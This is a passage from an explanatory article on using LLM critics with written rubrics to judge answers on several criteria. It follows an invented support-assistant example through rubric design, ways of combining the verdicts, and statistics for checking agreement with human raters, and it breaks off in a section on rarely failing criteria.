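# Judging LLM answers on several criteria at once with written rubrics

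## Rubrics, LLM critics and an answer judged on four criteria

A rubric is a written list of criteria, the qualities to be judged, such as tone. For each criterion, it describes what earns which result. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays and projects. Since 2023, developers have also given them to large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, so that one model can judge another's text. A model in this role is a critic; many papers call it an LLM judge or autorater. The critic reads an answer together with the rubric and returns a verdict on each criterion.

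*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) represents a rubric for a prompt x as a set of K criteria, R(x) = {c₁, c₂, …, c_K}. The rubric depends on x because different prompts can need different criteria. For example, a question about prices may need a criterion on citations that a greeting does not. The criteria are written in ordinary language, so any vagueness in their wording can carry over into the verdicts.

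*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for building critics, lets a critic judge a criterion as pass or fail, on an ordered scale, or by choosing from unordered categories. The critic can also answer that it cannot assess a criterion when the material provided is not enough to decide.

### The Tallyboard answer

Tallyboard is an invented planning product with an assistant that answers customers' questions. A user asks, "Can I export my board to a spreadsheet?" The assistant answers, "Yes. Open Settings and choose Export; it handles up to 10,000 rows [1]. If you need more, Gridmark does it better." The source behind the bracketed number grants 10,000 rows on the paid plan only. Gridmark, equally invented, is a competitor. Suppose the company judges its assistant with this rubric:

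| Criterion | Wording in the rubric | Possible verdicts | What the critic needs besides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The answer addresses what the user asked. | Pass, fail | The question |
| Tone | The answer follows the house style. | Level 1 to 3 | The house style |
| Citation | The cited source backs the claim that cites it. | Full, partial or no support | The text of the source |
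| Competitors | The answer keeps to the policy on competitors. | Pass, fail | A list of competitors and the policy |

The answer passes on relevance because the user wanted to know whether an export exists, and the assistant confirms that it does and gives the steps. Relevance can only be judged against the question, since the same three sentences would fail if the user had asked how to import a spreadsheet. An answer can also be relevant without being correct, as this one would be if the export button were in a different menu.

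The tone score is arguable because "Yes" followed by an instruction is brisk. A company that prizes short answers would give it the top level, but one that wants a friendly opening and an offer of further help would not. Until Tallyboard writes down which it prefers, two careful raters can disagree without either making a mistake, and a critic that agrees with one of them has only matched that person's taste. A rater may also find the remark about Gridmark offhand about the company's own product and mark the answer down under tone as well as under competitors. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide whether one remark can lower both scores.

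The citation partly supports the claim. The critic must find the passage on row limits in the source and compare it with the claim. The passage gives the figure of 10,000 but limits it to the paid plan, a condition the assistant left out. The claim is therefore true for customers on the paid plan and misleading for everyone else. The verdict is the same for both, because support depends only on the claim and its source. A rubric that allowed only pass and fail would need a rule for partial support. This criterion doesn't apply to the instruction to open Settings, which has no citation. A team that wants a source for every claim needs another criterion.

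The Tallyboard answer breaks the competitor rule. The critic needs a list of competitors because the name "Gridmark" doesn't identify it as a rival product. The rubric must also state which mentions are banned, since a customer might ask how to move boards over from Gridmark, and a useful reply would probably have to use the name. A policy could ban every mention, only unprompted ones, or only recommendations, and the Tallyboard answer fails under all three. The company might also make this criterion a gate, so that failing it fails the whole answer, but the gate applies only when the verdicts are combined, after the critic has judged this criterion.

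It is easy to leave out the extra material. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) list nine ways a rubric can fail, including "subjective language" and "ungrounded verification". A tone criterion without a house style fits "subjective language" well, and a citation criterion without the source text seems to fit "ungrounded verification". They planted such faults in good rubrics and asked a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to name the fault from the task instruction and the rubric. It correctly named ungrounded verification in none of 60 cases. A team therefore can't count on a model to detect that its rubric requires an impossible check.

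### One score or four

Educators call a rubric holistic if it leads to one overall grade and analytic if it leads to a separate mark for each criterion. Holistic grading is quicker, but students learn more from analytic grading about what to improve. Tallyboard's rubric is analytic. A critic using a holistic one might give 3 out of 5 both to the export answer and to an answer that stated the row limit correctly, left Gridmark out and was rude. The developers would have to fix quite different things in the two cases, but they couldn't tell which from the score.

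Summaries with opposite faults can get similar average ratings. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts rate machine-written news summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. One article was about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. One summary of it read smoothly but garbled the facts (the incident "was caught on a manhole cover"), and received 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. Another was accurate but repeated words ("camera camera camera"), and received 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. Their averages over the four criteria were 3.3 and 3.6, which makes the two summaries look nearly equal, with similar faults.

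The crowd workers who rated the same summaries distinguished much less between the criteria. They gave the smooth, inaccurate summary 3.4 for both fluency and consistency. Asking for separate scores therefore doesn't guarantee separate judgements, possibly because of halo, the spread of a general impression into every score. Rao and Callison-Burch say that one reason to have a critic judge each criterion independently is to reduce halo. They add that a team can then measure which criteria the critic judges unreliably, and that developers can work on the particular qualities that fail.

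Agreement with human graders has to be measured separately for each criterion, because agreement on an overall score does not guarantee agreement on the individual criteria. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared models with human graders on three sets of essays. On holistic (overall) scores, strong open-weight models, which anyone can download, reached a quadratic-weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of about 0.6. Agreement on analytic (per-criterion) scores was uneven.

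The word "rubric" has no settled definition. In strict educational usage, a rubric must describe several levels of quality for each criterion, and a list of yes-or-no items is only a checklist. Researchers on language models use the word more loosely. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) count such lists as a third type, the atomic rubric, in which each criterion is a minimal statement that is either true or false of the answer. They are stricter about the holistic rubric, which they treat as a forerunner of rubrics proper. Tallyboard's competitor criterion is already close to atomic. Its tone criterion would be hard to split into true-or-false statements without losing something, since an answer can obey every small rule of a house style and still sound wrong.

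### History: from human raters to prompted critics

Rating machine-written text on several criteria long predates language models. For *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) asked people to score sentences from three human and three machine translations of a Russian book on cybernetics for intelligibility and fidelity to the original. To build the scales, he sorted about 200 sentences into nine piles by quality and wrote a description of each pile. The description of level 4 for intelligibility begins, "Masquerades as an intelligible sentence". For fidelity, raters read the translation first and then scored how much the original added to it. Carroll pointed out that a perfectly clear translation can contradict the original, which is roughly the trouble with Tallyboard's citation. In his data, though, the two scales were highly correlated.

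Carroll also considered counting words, but objected that if such a measure of quality existed, the builders of translation programs could use it to produce their translations, which would make evaluation circular.

Counting shared words was still popular for a time because it was cheap. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, measure how many words or word sequences a machine's text shares with a reference text. This works poorly for Tallyboard. If the reference is "Yes. Open Settings and choose Export; on the paid plan it handles up to 10,000 rows," the assistant's second sentence scores very well because it lacks only "on the paid plan," while a correct answer in different words scores badly. Neither metric measures tone, and mentioning Gridmark lowers the score no more than any other surplus words would.

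Researchers knew about the weakness. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) tested a wide range of word-based and grammar-based metrics for natural language generation (NLG) and found that they only weakly reflected human judgements. According to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), the old metrics stayed popular because nobody had a feasible alternative. How closely a metric matched human judgements also depended on the criterion. When Fabbri and colleagues ranked whole summarization systems, ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, had a correlation (Kendall's tau) with the experts' ratings of 0.53 for consistency but 0.25 for coherence.

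In 2023 two papers gave written criteria directly to language models. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave several models and three English teachers the same instructions and questions for rating 400 short stories on grammaticality, cohesiveness, likability and relevance to the writing prompt. People wrote half the stories, and the older model GPT-2 wrote the other half. The teachers, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT (both from OpenAI) clearly preferred the human stories, while the weaker models showed no clear preference. On individual stories, text-davinci-003 agreed with the teachers most on relevance (Kendall's tau of 0.38 for human stories and 0.43 for GPT-2's) and least on grammaticality (0.14 and 0.12).

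That order may surprise anyone who thinks of grammar as the easy, mechanical criterion. Chiang and Lee suggest that relevance was easy to check against the prompt, whereas their instructions did not define a grammatical error. One teacher rejected ChatGPT's grammar rating because ChatGPT had counted punctuation mistakes as grammar mistakes. Tallyboard's tone criterion is open to the same kind of disagreement.

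The other paper came from Microsoft. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, wrote a prompt that defines one criterion in a few sentences, let the model draw up its own evaluation steps, and then asked for a score from 1 to 5. Each request covered a single criterion, an arrangement known as a per-criterion call. Because models tend to repeat one favourite whole number, often 3, the method weights each possible score sᵢ by the probability p(sᵢ) that the model gives it:

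score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

A model that puts 60 per cent on 3 and 40 per cent on 4 thus yields 3.4. On the SummEval ratings, Liu and colleagues report these rank correlations with human scores for individual summaries, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation:

| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |
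| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 |

GPT-4 outperforms ROUGE-1 by a wide margin on every criterion. UniEval, a 2022 evaluator built on the smaller language model T5, had already closed much of that gap, and GPT-4 barely improved on it for coherence. The practical advantage of a prompted critic is that a developer can add a criterion by writing a paragraph. However, in the same paper, the critic scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even when human judges preferred the human-written ones.

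Word-overlap metrics were still in use after 2023. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of published practice, found that they predominated and called this concerning.

### Rubrics in 2026

Evaluation researchers now describe rubrics as standard. Rao and Callison-Burch call LLM judges the default way to evaluate generated text at scale, and judges with rubrics indispensable for tasks where no program can check success. Aich and colleagues, most of them at the company Snorkel AI, consider rubrics central to both evaluating and training language models. These researchers build or study rubric tools, and their opinions do not rest on a count of users. The amount of published work is somewhat better evidence of how common rubrics are. The survey by Chen and colleagues has chapters on constructing rubrics, evaluating with them and training on them, and another survey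 that covers only training followed within months.

Developers can also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scores well. For open-ended tasks, which have no single correct result to compare with, a critic with a rubric can supply that score. If developers use the same rubric to train the model and to judge its answers, they create the circularity that Carroll wanted to avoid.

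A faulty rubric does more damage in that position, and experts do write faulty ones. Aich and colleagues examined expert-written rubrics from GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents. In 10 of the 48 rubrics, the less essential requirements tended to carry more of the score. GPT-5.5 simulated five expert personas per task to judge which requirements were essential, so the figure compares the rubric writers' weights with simulated expert opinion.

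## Designing a critic for several criteria

### Splitting and wording the criteria

A team designing a critic first splits "a good answer" into criteria that each test one thing. Rao and Callison-Burch take this rule from educational measurement and give "The response is accurate and well-written" as a criterion that breaks it. An accurate but clumsy answer has no right verdict on that criterion, and if an answer fails, nobody can tell whether the accuracy or the writing was at fault. The pair take two more rules from the same field. A description should name something a rater can observe, such as three peer-reviewed sources, instead of asking for "excellent research". A criterion should also measure the quality the team cares about, such as helpfulness, and not something that may or may not accompany it, such as length. Their framework, Autorubric, enforces none of these rules.

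*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) sets stricter rules for the experts who write criteria for its benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. Each criterion must test one fact, so naming Ares as the god of war and naming his parents are two criteria. No two criteria may grade the same information. "Bob is the victim" and "Larry killed Bob" overlap, because an answer with the wrong victim fails both, so the second should be only "Larry was the killer". Together, the criteria must cover the whole ideal response. Each must also contain the correct value, such as 12 metres for the length of a side, so the critic doesn't have to work it out.

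That last rule depends on having a separate rubric for each problem. Tallyboard uses one rubric for every question its customers ask, so it can't write "10,000 rows, on the paid plan only" into the citation criterion and has to give the critic the source instead. The rule against overlap does carry over. It means that the remark about Gridmark should count under competitors and not lower the tone score as well. Tallyboard could give its critic these texts:

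| Criterion | Text for the critic |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Pass: the answer deals with the question the user asked. Fail: it deals with something else. Ignore whether the answer is true. |
| Tone | Level 3: answers first, in plain words, and offers further help. Level 2: answers first, in plain words, but offers no further help. Level 1: anything else. Ignore remarks about other companies' products. |
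| Citation | Full: the source states the whole claim. Partial: the source backs part of the claim, or backs it under a condition that the claim omits. None: the source does not back the claim. Cannot assess: the source text is missing. With several citations, return the lowest verdict. |
| Competitors | Fail: the answer names a product on the attached list that the user did not name first. Pass: it does not. |

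The critic is told to ignore other companies' products because it could otherwise mistake "If you need more, Gridmark does it better" for an offer of further help and award level 3 instead of level 2. The competitor criterion would let the assistant recommend Gridmark to a customer who had brought it up. A company that objects to this needs a fifth criterion, because rewording the competitor criterion to say "names or recommends" would make it test two things at once.

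Concrete wording probably makes verdicts more consistent, but the evidence is indirect. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two critics judge AI-written research reports on 931 criteria, the critics disagreed on 27.9 per cent of verdicts about critical analysis and on 14 to 15 per cent of those about enumeration and depth. Analysis may be harder to judge however the criterion is worded. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a program given only the rubric text predicted critics' verdicts better than chance, and attributes this partly to ambiguous wording. But some criteria require things that few answers contain, and a program could learn to predict failure on those even if the critic made no mistakes.

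Two checks for vague wording take little effort. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends checking that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a task, and the same test works for a criterion. Patel and colleagues tried their rubrics with several critics and rewrote the criteria on which the critics repeatedly reported low confidence.

### Choosing the possible verdicts

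Pass or fail suits a criterion with a threshold that the team can defend, such as relevance in Tallyboard's rubric. Ordered levels suit a quality that comes in degrees, such as tone. The citation verdicts of full, partial and no support are levels rather than categories, because they run from best to worst. Categories have no order. Tallyboard could, for instance, classify the fault in a weak citation as a missing condition, a wrong figure or an unrelated source. That would help developers fix the fault, but the result couldn't be included in an average until someone gave each category a value. Autorubric lets the designer give every option a value between 0 and 1, and the steps between levels don't have to be equal.

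More levels carry more information only if the critic can tell them apart. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific answers. It used two fairly small critics, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, and took the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct. In seven of eight settings, the critics were more consistent across repeated judgments when they gave ratings. With ratings, accuracy rose in three of four settings for the weaker critic and fell in all four for the stronger one. The comparison used no human labels, so it doesn't show which form people would agree with more. Tallyboard has a description for each of its three levels, which would be hard to write for the eleven levels of a 0-to-10 scale.

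The critic also needs a way to decline to give a verdict. Anthropic advises telling it to return "Unknown" when it lacks information, because otherwise it may make something up. If the page behind the Tallyboard citation fails to load, a verdict of "none" would count a fault in the company's own system against the assistant. A critic could also use "Unknown" to avoid hard cases, so Autorubric's standard prompt limits it to problems such as missing attachments and garbled text. If an answer has no citation, the criterion doesn't apply. Tallyboard should record this separately from a missing source, because only the missing source needs repair.

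### Evidence, reasons and output format

Once the critic has the question, the house style, the source text and the list of competitors, the designer can ask it to point to the passage behind each verdict. For the Tallyboard citation it might return this:

```
{"criterion": "citation",
 "answer_quote": "it handles up to 10,000 rows",
 "source_quote": "Paid plans can export up to 10,000 rows.",
 "verdict": "partial",
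 "reason": "The answer leaves out the limit to paid plans."}
```

With a fixed format such as this one (JSON, a common notation for data), a program can read the verdict and reject a reply that lacks a field or uses a verdict outside the list. The program can also check that both quotations appear word for word in the answer and the source. This catches an invented quotation but not a poor inference. For example, a critic could copy the source correctly, overlook "Paid plans" and return "full". Quotations also can't show that something is absent, because when an answer doesn't mention competitors, there is no passage to quote.

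Autorubric requires a reason of one or two sentences for every verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these explanations are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for the verdict first worked slightly better than asking for the reason first, which is meant to make the critic think before it decides. The verdict-first order had the highest accuracy of three arrangements in five of eight settings, and in seven its reasons fitted the verdicts more often than those from the reason-first order. They suggest that a wrong reason can lead a weak critic to a wrong verdict. The order probably matters less for models that reason at length before they write any reply.

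Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a scoring method called RULERS around checked quotations. First, a language model turns a human-written rubric into a checklist, 20 items long in their tests, with rules for the evidence each item needs. The program stores the checklist with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and reuses it unchanged for every text it scores. Next, the critic reads the text as numbered sentences and gives each item 0 points (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). For each criterion it has to copy out quotations and give the number of the sentence that each comes from, and the program checks them. The points dⱼ for the n items under one criterion become a share between 0 and 1:

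share = Σ dⱼ / 2n

Three items with 2, 1 and 1 points give 4/6, or 0.67. On a scale from 1 to 5 that comes to 3.67, which rounds to 4.

A short quotation isn't enough evidence for some criteria. For tone, RULERS has the critic make a statement about the whole text and cite a few representative passages. For criteria that no passage can settle, RULERS lowers the critic's stated confidence or marks the text for human review.

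The last stage corrects for critics that score more harshly or leniently than people. The method uses 200 texts with human scores to learn how the checklist results relate to those scores, then matches the two by rank. A text that the critic ranks above 80 per cent of the 200 gets the score at the same point in the human ranking.

In 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and model, RULERS agreed with human scores better than four other methods did. On student essays judged by GPT-4o-mini, its quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.71, against 0.46 for a prompt that simply asked for a score. RULERS had an advantage in this comparison because only it had the 200 human-scored texts. With the same correction, the simple prompt reached 0.54, so a good part of the gap remains. The quotations explain little of it, since removing them lowered kappa by only 0.02 to 0.05 across the four datasets, which could be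 chance. They are probably more useful to people who audit the verdicts. Hong and colleagues measured agreement on overall scores only, so their results don't show whether the method improves the verdict on any single criterion, such as tone.

Fixing the checklist in advance makes scoring consistent, but it ties the scores to one draft of the checklist. When GPT-4o converted each rubric into a checklist three times, the drafts differed a good deal. For a rubric on summaries, the number of items calling for a quotation from a single sentence averaged about 12, with a standard deviation of 7. A different draft might have produced different scores, so a person should read the checklist before the program locks it.

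### One call or several

A designer can have each critic judge all the criteria in one whole-rubric call or make a separate per-criterion call for each. With N critics and M criteria, the first design takes N calls per answer and the second takes N × M. If Tallyboard had three critics judge its four criteria, each answer would need 3 whole-rubric calls or 12 per-criterion calls.

The main argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which a verdict on one criterion influences the verdicts on others. A critic that has just failed the answer for promoting Gridmark may be stricter about its tone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses both arrangements but makes separate calls its main method for this reason, citing research on human raters that goes back to 1920. Anthropic also suggests an isolated critic for each quality. With separate calls, each prompt contains only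 the evidence it needs, and Tallyboard can reword its tone criterion without changing the prompt for the citation verdicts. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, judging all criteria together generally made the verdicts worse, mostly those of the smaller critic.

The arguments for a single call are that it costs less and that it handles overlap between criteria better. A critic given the whole rubric can count the Gridmark remark under competitors and leave the tone score alone. A critic given only the tone criterion has no information that another call covers competitors, so the designer has to put every such boundary in writing. Hong and colleagues use one call for the whole rubric and try to limit halo by telling the critic not to give all criteria the same score unless it justifies each one. But some answers are equally good on every criterion, and this instruction might lead the critic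 to give them uneven scores.

Separate calls don't multiply the cost exactly by M, because the instructions and the answer are only part of what a provider bills. Hong and colleagues counted tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure use, for each text that GPT-4o-mini scored:

| Method | Essays (ASAP 2.0) | Summaries (SummHF) | Learners' essays (DREsS) | Text from data (WebNLG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
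| One prompt, one overall score | 1,421 | 1,533 | 1,048 | 486 |
| A separate score for each quality | 5,774 | 3,843 | 3,936 | 2,104 |
| RULERS, whole rubric with quotations | 4,812 | 3,440 | 3,592 | 1,869 |

Scoring each quality separately used 2.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as asking for one overall score. RULERS used nearly as many tokens as separate scoring, even though it scores in a single call, because its long checklist and written evidence also use tokens. A team that wants quotations for every criterion therefore saves fewer tokens by merging its calls than the N × M count suggests.

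Providers often charge less for a part of the prompt that repeats from call to call. Rao and Callison-Burch rely on this discount to offset the price of separate calls, which they run in parallel to save time. *RubriX* (2026) identifies a further expense, which is that the critic processes every level description again for each answer. It proposes a model that takes the criterion as a question and the levels as options, and returns a probability for each option in one pass. Such a model writes no text, so it can't give a reason or a quotation. It would therefore suit Tallyboard's relevance criterion better than its citation criterion.

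Autorubric uses the per-criterion design throughout. The user supplies the task, the rubric and the answers, and the program sends a separate request for each combination of criterion and critic. Its standard prompt includes an instruction to ignore the overall quality of the answer. For criteria with several options, the program shuffles their order, because many critics tend to choose options in certain positions. It can also add graded examples, by default three for each criterion, and balances their verdicts so that they don't bias the critic towards passing answers.

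The examples seem to help a little. On RiceChem, a set of human-graded chemistry exam answers, five examples raised one critic's accuracy on 819 verdicts from 78.0 to 80.7 per cent. Of those verdicts, 54 improved and 32 got worse. A smaller, older model that other researchers had trained on the task reached 86.8 per cent. Rao and Callison-Burch found no set of safeguards that helped every critic they tried.

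When several critics judge the same criterion, Autorubric by default uses the majority verdict for pass or fail, the mean for ordered levels and the most common choice for categories, but users can change the rule. For its criterion on competitors, Tallyboard might fail an answer if any of three critics finds a violation, which would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

A team can use different arrangements for different criteria in the same rubric. Tallyboard could judge relevance and tone in one call, since both need little besides the conversation, and judge the citation in a separate call that includes the source text. Ordinary code might be able to check for the name "Gridmark" without a critic, and Anthropic recommends using code wherever it can do the job.

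### Combining the verdicts

To get a single number, the team gives each verdict a value and each criterion a weight. Suppose Tallyboard counts tone level 2 as 0.75, because it considers a plain answer without an offer of help nearly good enough, and partial support as 0.5:

| Criterion | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Tone | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
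| Citation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Competitors | 0 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The weighted average is 0.70. Anthropic lists three ways to turn such scores into a decision: the total must reach a threshold, every part must pass, or a mix of the two. The Tallyboard answer passes with a threshold of 0.65, but it fails if passing the competitor criterion is required.

Like a holistic score, the average doesn't show which faults produced it. A friendly answer that addressed the question, left Gridmark out and cited a source unrelated to the claim would get 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.1, which is also 0.70. A small weight is also a poor way to express a rule that the company never wants broken. In the Tallyboard answer, repairing the citation would raise the total by 0.15 and removing Gridmark by only 0.10, so the citation would look like the more important fix, even though the mention of Gridmark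 may be what keeps the answer from being sent.

Autorubric can also treat a criterion as a penalty, with a negative weight. It adds up the products of value and weight and divides by the positive weights alone:

score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

It then limits the score to between 0 and 1. If the penalty for naming a competitor is 0.1, the Tallyboard answer gets (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.9, or 0.67. Without mentioning Gridmark, it would get 0.78. A penalty of 0.9 would reduce every answer that names a competitor to 0, as a gate would.

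The overall score can depend heavily on how a "cannot assess" verdict is counted. By default, Autorubric skips the criterion and divides by the remaining weights. If the source page didn't load, the Tallyboard answer would then score 0.55 / 0.7, or 0.79, which is higher than if the critic could read the source. Counting the missing verdict as a failure would give 0.55, and half credit would again give 0.70. Patel and colleagues instead have their critic return a score and a confidence for each criterion, both between 0 and 1, and average the products of the two. A doubtful pass then earns less than a certain one, while a failure earns 0 either way, so the critic's uncertainty can only lower the answer's score.

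Gates make the critic's errors matter more, as well as the assistant's. If the critic wrongly fails 5 per cent of good answers on each of four gates, and these errors are independent, it rejects 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, of good answers. Tallyboard should therefore make a criterion a gate only if breaching it is serious and the critic judges it reliably.

Weights usually come from someone's judgement about what matters, but a team that has old overall marks can estimate the weights from those. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for the RiceChem data, which came without weights, using the teaching assistants' total marks. For three of the four exam questions, the estimated weights explained at least 98.5 per cent of the variation in marks. Exam totals are sums by design, so weights would probably explain less of the variation in overall ratings of support answers. LLM-Rubric, a 2024 method,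 uses human ratings to learn a more flexible way of combining the criteria.

### Who should write the criteria

Writing criteria by hand is slow. Patel and colleagues report about 11 hours of expert work per problem, including the problem, reference answer, rubric and reviews. They barred contributors from using language models. A model can draft a rubric in seconds. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) gives a typical prompt as a baseline. The model reads only the user's request, sketches what a strong answer would cover and how an answer might fail, and writes four to seven questions that a critic can check independently.

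For "Can I export my board to a spreadsheet?", such a rubric might well include criteria for confirming that the board can be exported and giving the steps. It couldn't include Tallyboard's rule on competitors, because the rule can't be inferred from the request. The company decides that rule and its house style, and a model can help phrase them once someone supplies them.

Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, tested whether models write good criteria for more general qualities, using a procedure called GER-Eval. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, a description of a task, sometimes with examples of good and bad outputs. The models wrote criteria with definitions and scales, then used them to score texts from four datasets that already had human criteria and scores: open-ended conversation (USR), chatbot replies (HelpSteer2), news summaries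 (SummEval) and summaries of biomedical papers (SumPubMed).

Each model wrote five to eight criteria per dataset. For chatbot replies, between 67 and 100 per cent of a model's distinct criteria matched one in the human rubric, and for news summaries 20 to 80 per cent did. These figures don't measure how many of the human criteria the model missed, and missing a criterion is more dangerous in a rubric than including one that people hadn't thought of.

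Siro and colleagues then had other models apply the criteria that GPT-4o and Llama had written. They measured how well the scores agreed with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when they hardly agree at all:

| Who wrote the criteria | Conversation | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.02 to 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.00 to 0.19 |

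On conversation, then, a criterion such as coherence meant much the same to different models. On biomedical summaries, even "relevance" and "clarity" did not.

The criteria the models wrote don't fully explain this, because the models seem to have had trouble judging the biomedical summaries whoever wrote the criteria. Even when they applied the human-written criteria, their scores had rank correlations with the human scores of only −0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for conversation. All five models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better on specialised text. The result still suggests that Tallyboard could safely let a model draft its tone criterion but should take more care with citations, where the critic has to compare facts.

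Model-written and human-written rubrics can also lead to different scores for the same answers. In *RubricRAG* (2026), the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.33 to 0.55. It was highest when the model was given human-written rubrics for similar questions before writing its own. A company with a few well-made rubrics can likewise give them to a model as examples for writing new ones.

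Anthropic holds that the people closest to the product and its users, including product managers and salespeople, are best placed to define success. At Tallyboard, the support staff would know which brisk answers annoy customers, and the marketing department would know why Gridmark is on the list. These colleagues are unlikely to get the criteria right the first time. Siro and colleagues describe earlier work in which people kept changing their criteria as they looked at more outputs. Scores from before and after a change can't be compared, so the team should number the versions of its rubric and judge a fixed set of answers again with each new version.

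## What it takes to validate a criterion against human judgement

A team validates a criterion by comparing the critic's verdicts on it with human labels, which are the verdicts of people who judged the same answers by the same rubric. Tallyboard needs four comparisons, one for each criterion.

### One figure for the whole rubric

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that AI agents act on, pools agreement across criteria, as is typical. Three psychologists and an LLM critic scored 1,080 rubric items as 0, 1 or 2, and the critic matched the human score on 91.8 per cent of them. Four criteria with agreement of 100, 99, 98 and 70 per cent would give the same average, so a pooled figure can hide a weak criterion. At Tallyboard, the weak one could be the competitor criterion, which the company may want to use as a gate.

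Pooling also hides the direction of the errors. In *Agent-ValueBench*, the most common disagreement was a critic giving a 2 where a human gave a 1, which is too much credit for a partly met criterion. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found strong leniency of the same kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each and got only 4.7 per cent of its verdicts wrong. But it accepted 10.4 per cent of the points that an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that an answer contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, and the critic was wrong more than a third of the time on those lines. Zhu recommends reporting both error rates for every line, which shows a team what to reword.

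Errors add up across criteria. If four verdicts are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right on only 66 per cent of answers. That share would be 90 per cent if the errors always fell on the same answers, and 60 per cent if no answer had more than one error.

KR-20, a measure of how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it, can be calculated from the critic's verdicts alone. It can't replace human labels, though, because it doesn't separate the critic's accuracy from the choice of answers. Zhu calculated it for the critic's verdicts and for the correct ones, and got 0.522 and 0.523, so a critic that never erred would have got almost the same value. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.7 per cent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

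*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a list of questions for documenting LLM critics, includes one on whether a team reports unaggregated results. *iRULER* (2026), a study of rubric-based feedback on writing, reports agreement this way, with a quadratic-weighted kappa for each criterion as well as for the total score. It compares the critic with two English tutors on 96 essays.

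### Agreement statistics

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the critic and the human label match. It includes matches that would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa removes these:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters assigned their verdicts at random, with each rater still giving each verdict as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

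Plain kappa treats a tone score of 1 against a human 3 as no worse than a 2 against a 3. The quadratic-weighted form gives each pair of levels i and j on a scale of k levels a penalty:

wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

Here oᵢⱼ is the observed share of each pair of levels, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. On Tallyboard's three-level tone scale, the penalty is 1/4 for a difference of one level and 1 for a difference of two.

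A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. The mean offset is the critic's average score minus the human average, and a steady negative offset is a sign of severity. Suppose people give half of a set of answers level 2 for tone and the other half level 3, while the critic scores every answer exactly one level lower. The statistics then differ widely:

| Statistic | Value here | What it misses |
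|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% | Matches due to chance, and the size of a disagreement |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.33 | The size of a disagreement |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.33 | The direction of the errors |
| Correlation | 1.00 | A steady offset |
| Mean offset | −1 level | Errors in opposite directions, which cancel out |

Which value matters depends on the use. If Tallyboard only wants to know which of two versions of its assistant has the better tone, this critic is perfect. But if the company used the critic's scores to block every answer at level 1, it would block half of all answers, even though no human rater scored any answer that low. A team should therefore report the offset alongside a measure of agreement.

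### A criterion that rarely fails

Raw agreement misleads most when the thing a criterion looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of 5,000 Tallyboard answers name a competitor in breach of the rule, a prevalence of 2 per cent. The critic catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 147 others:

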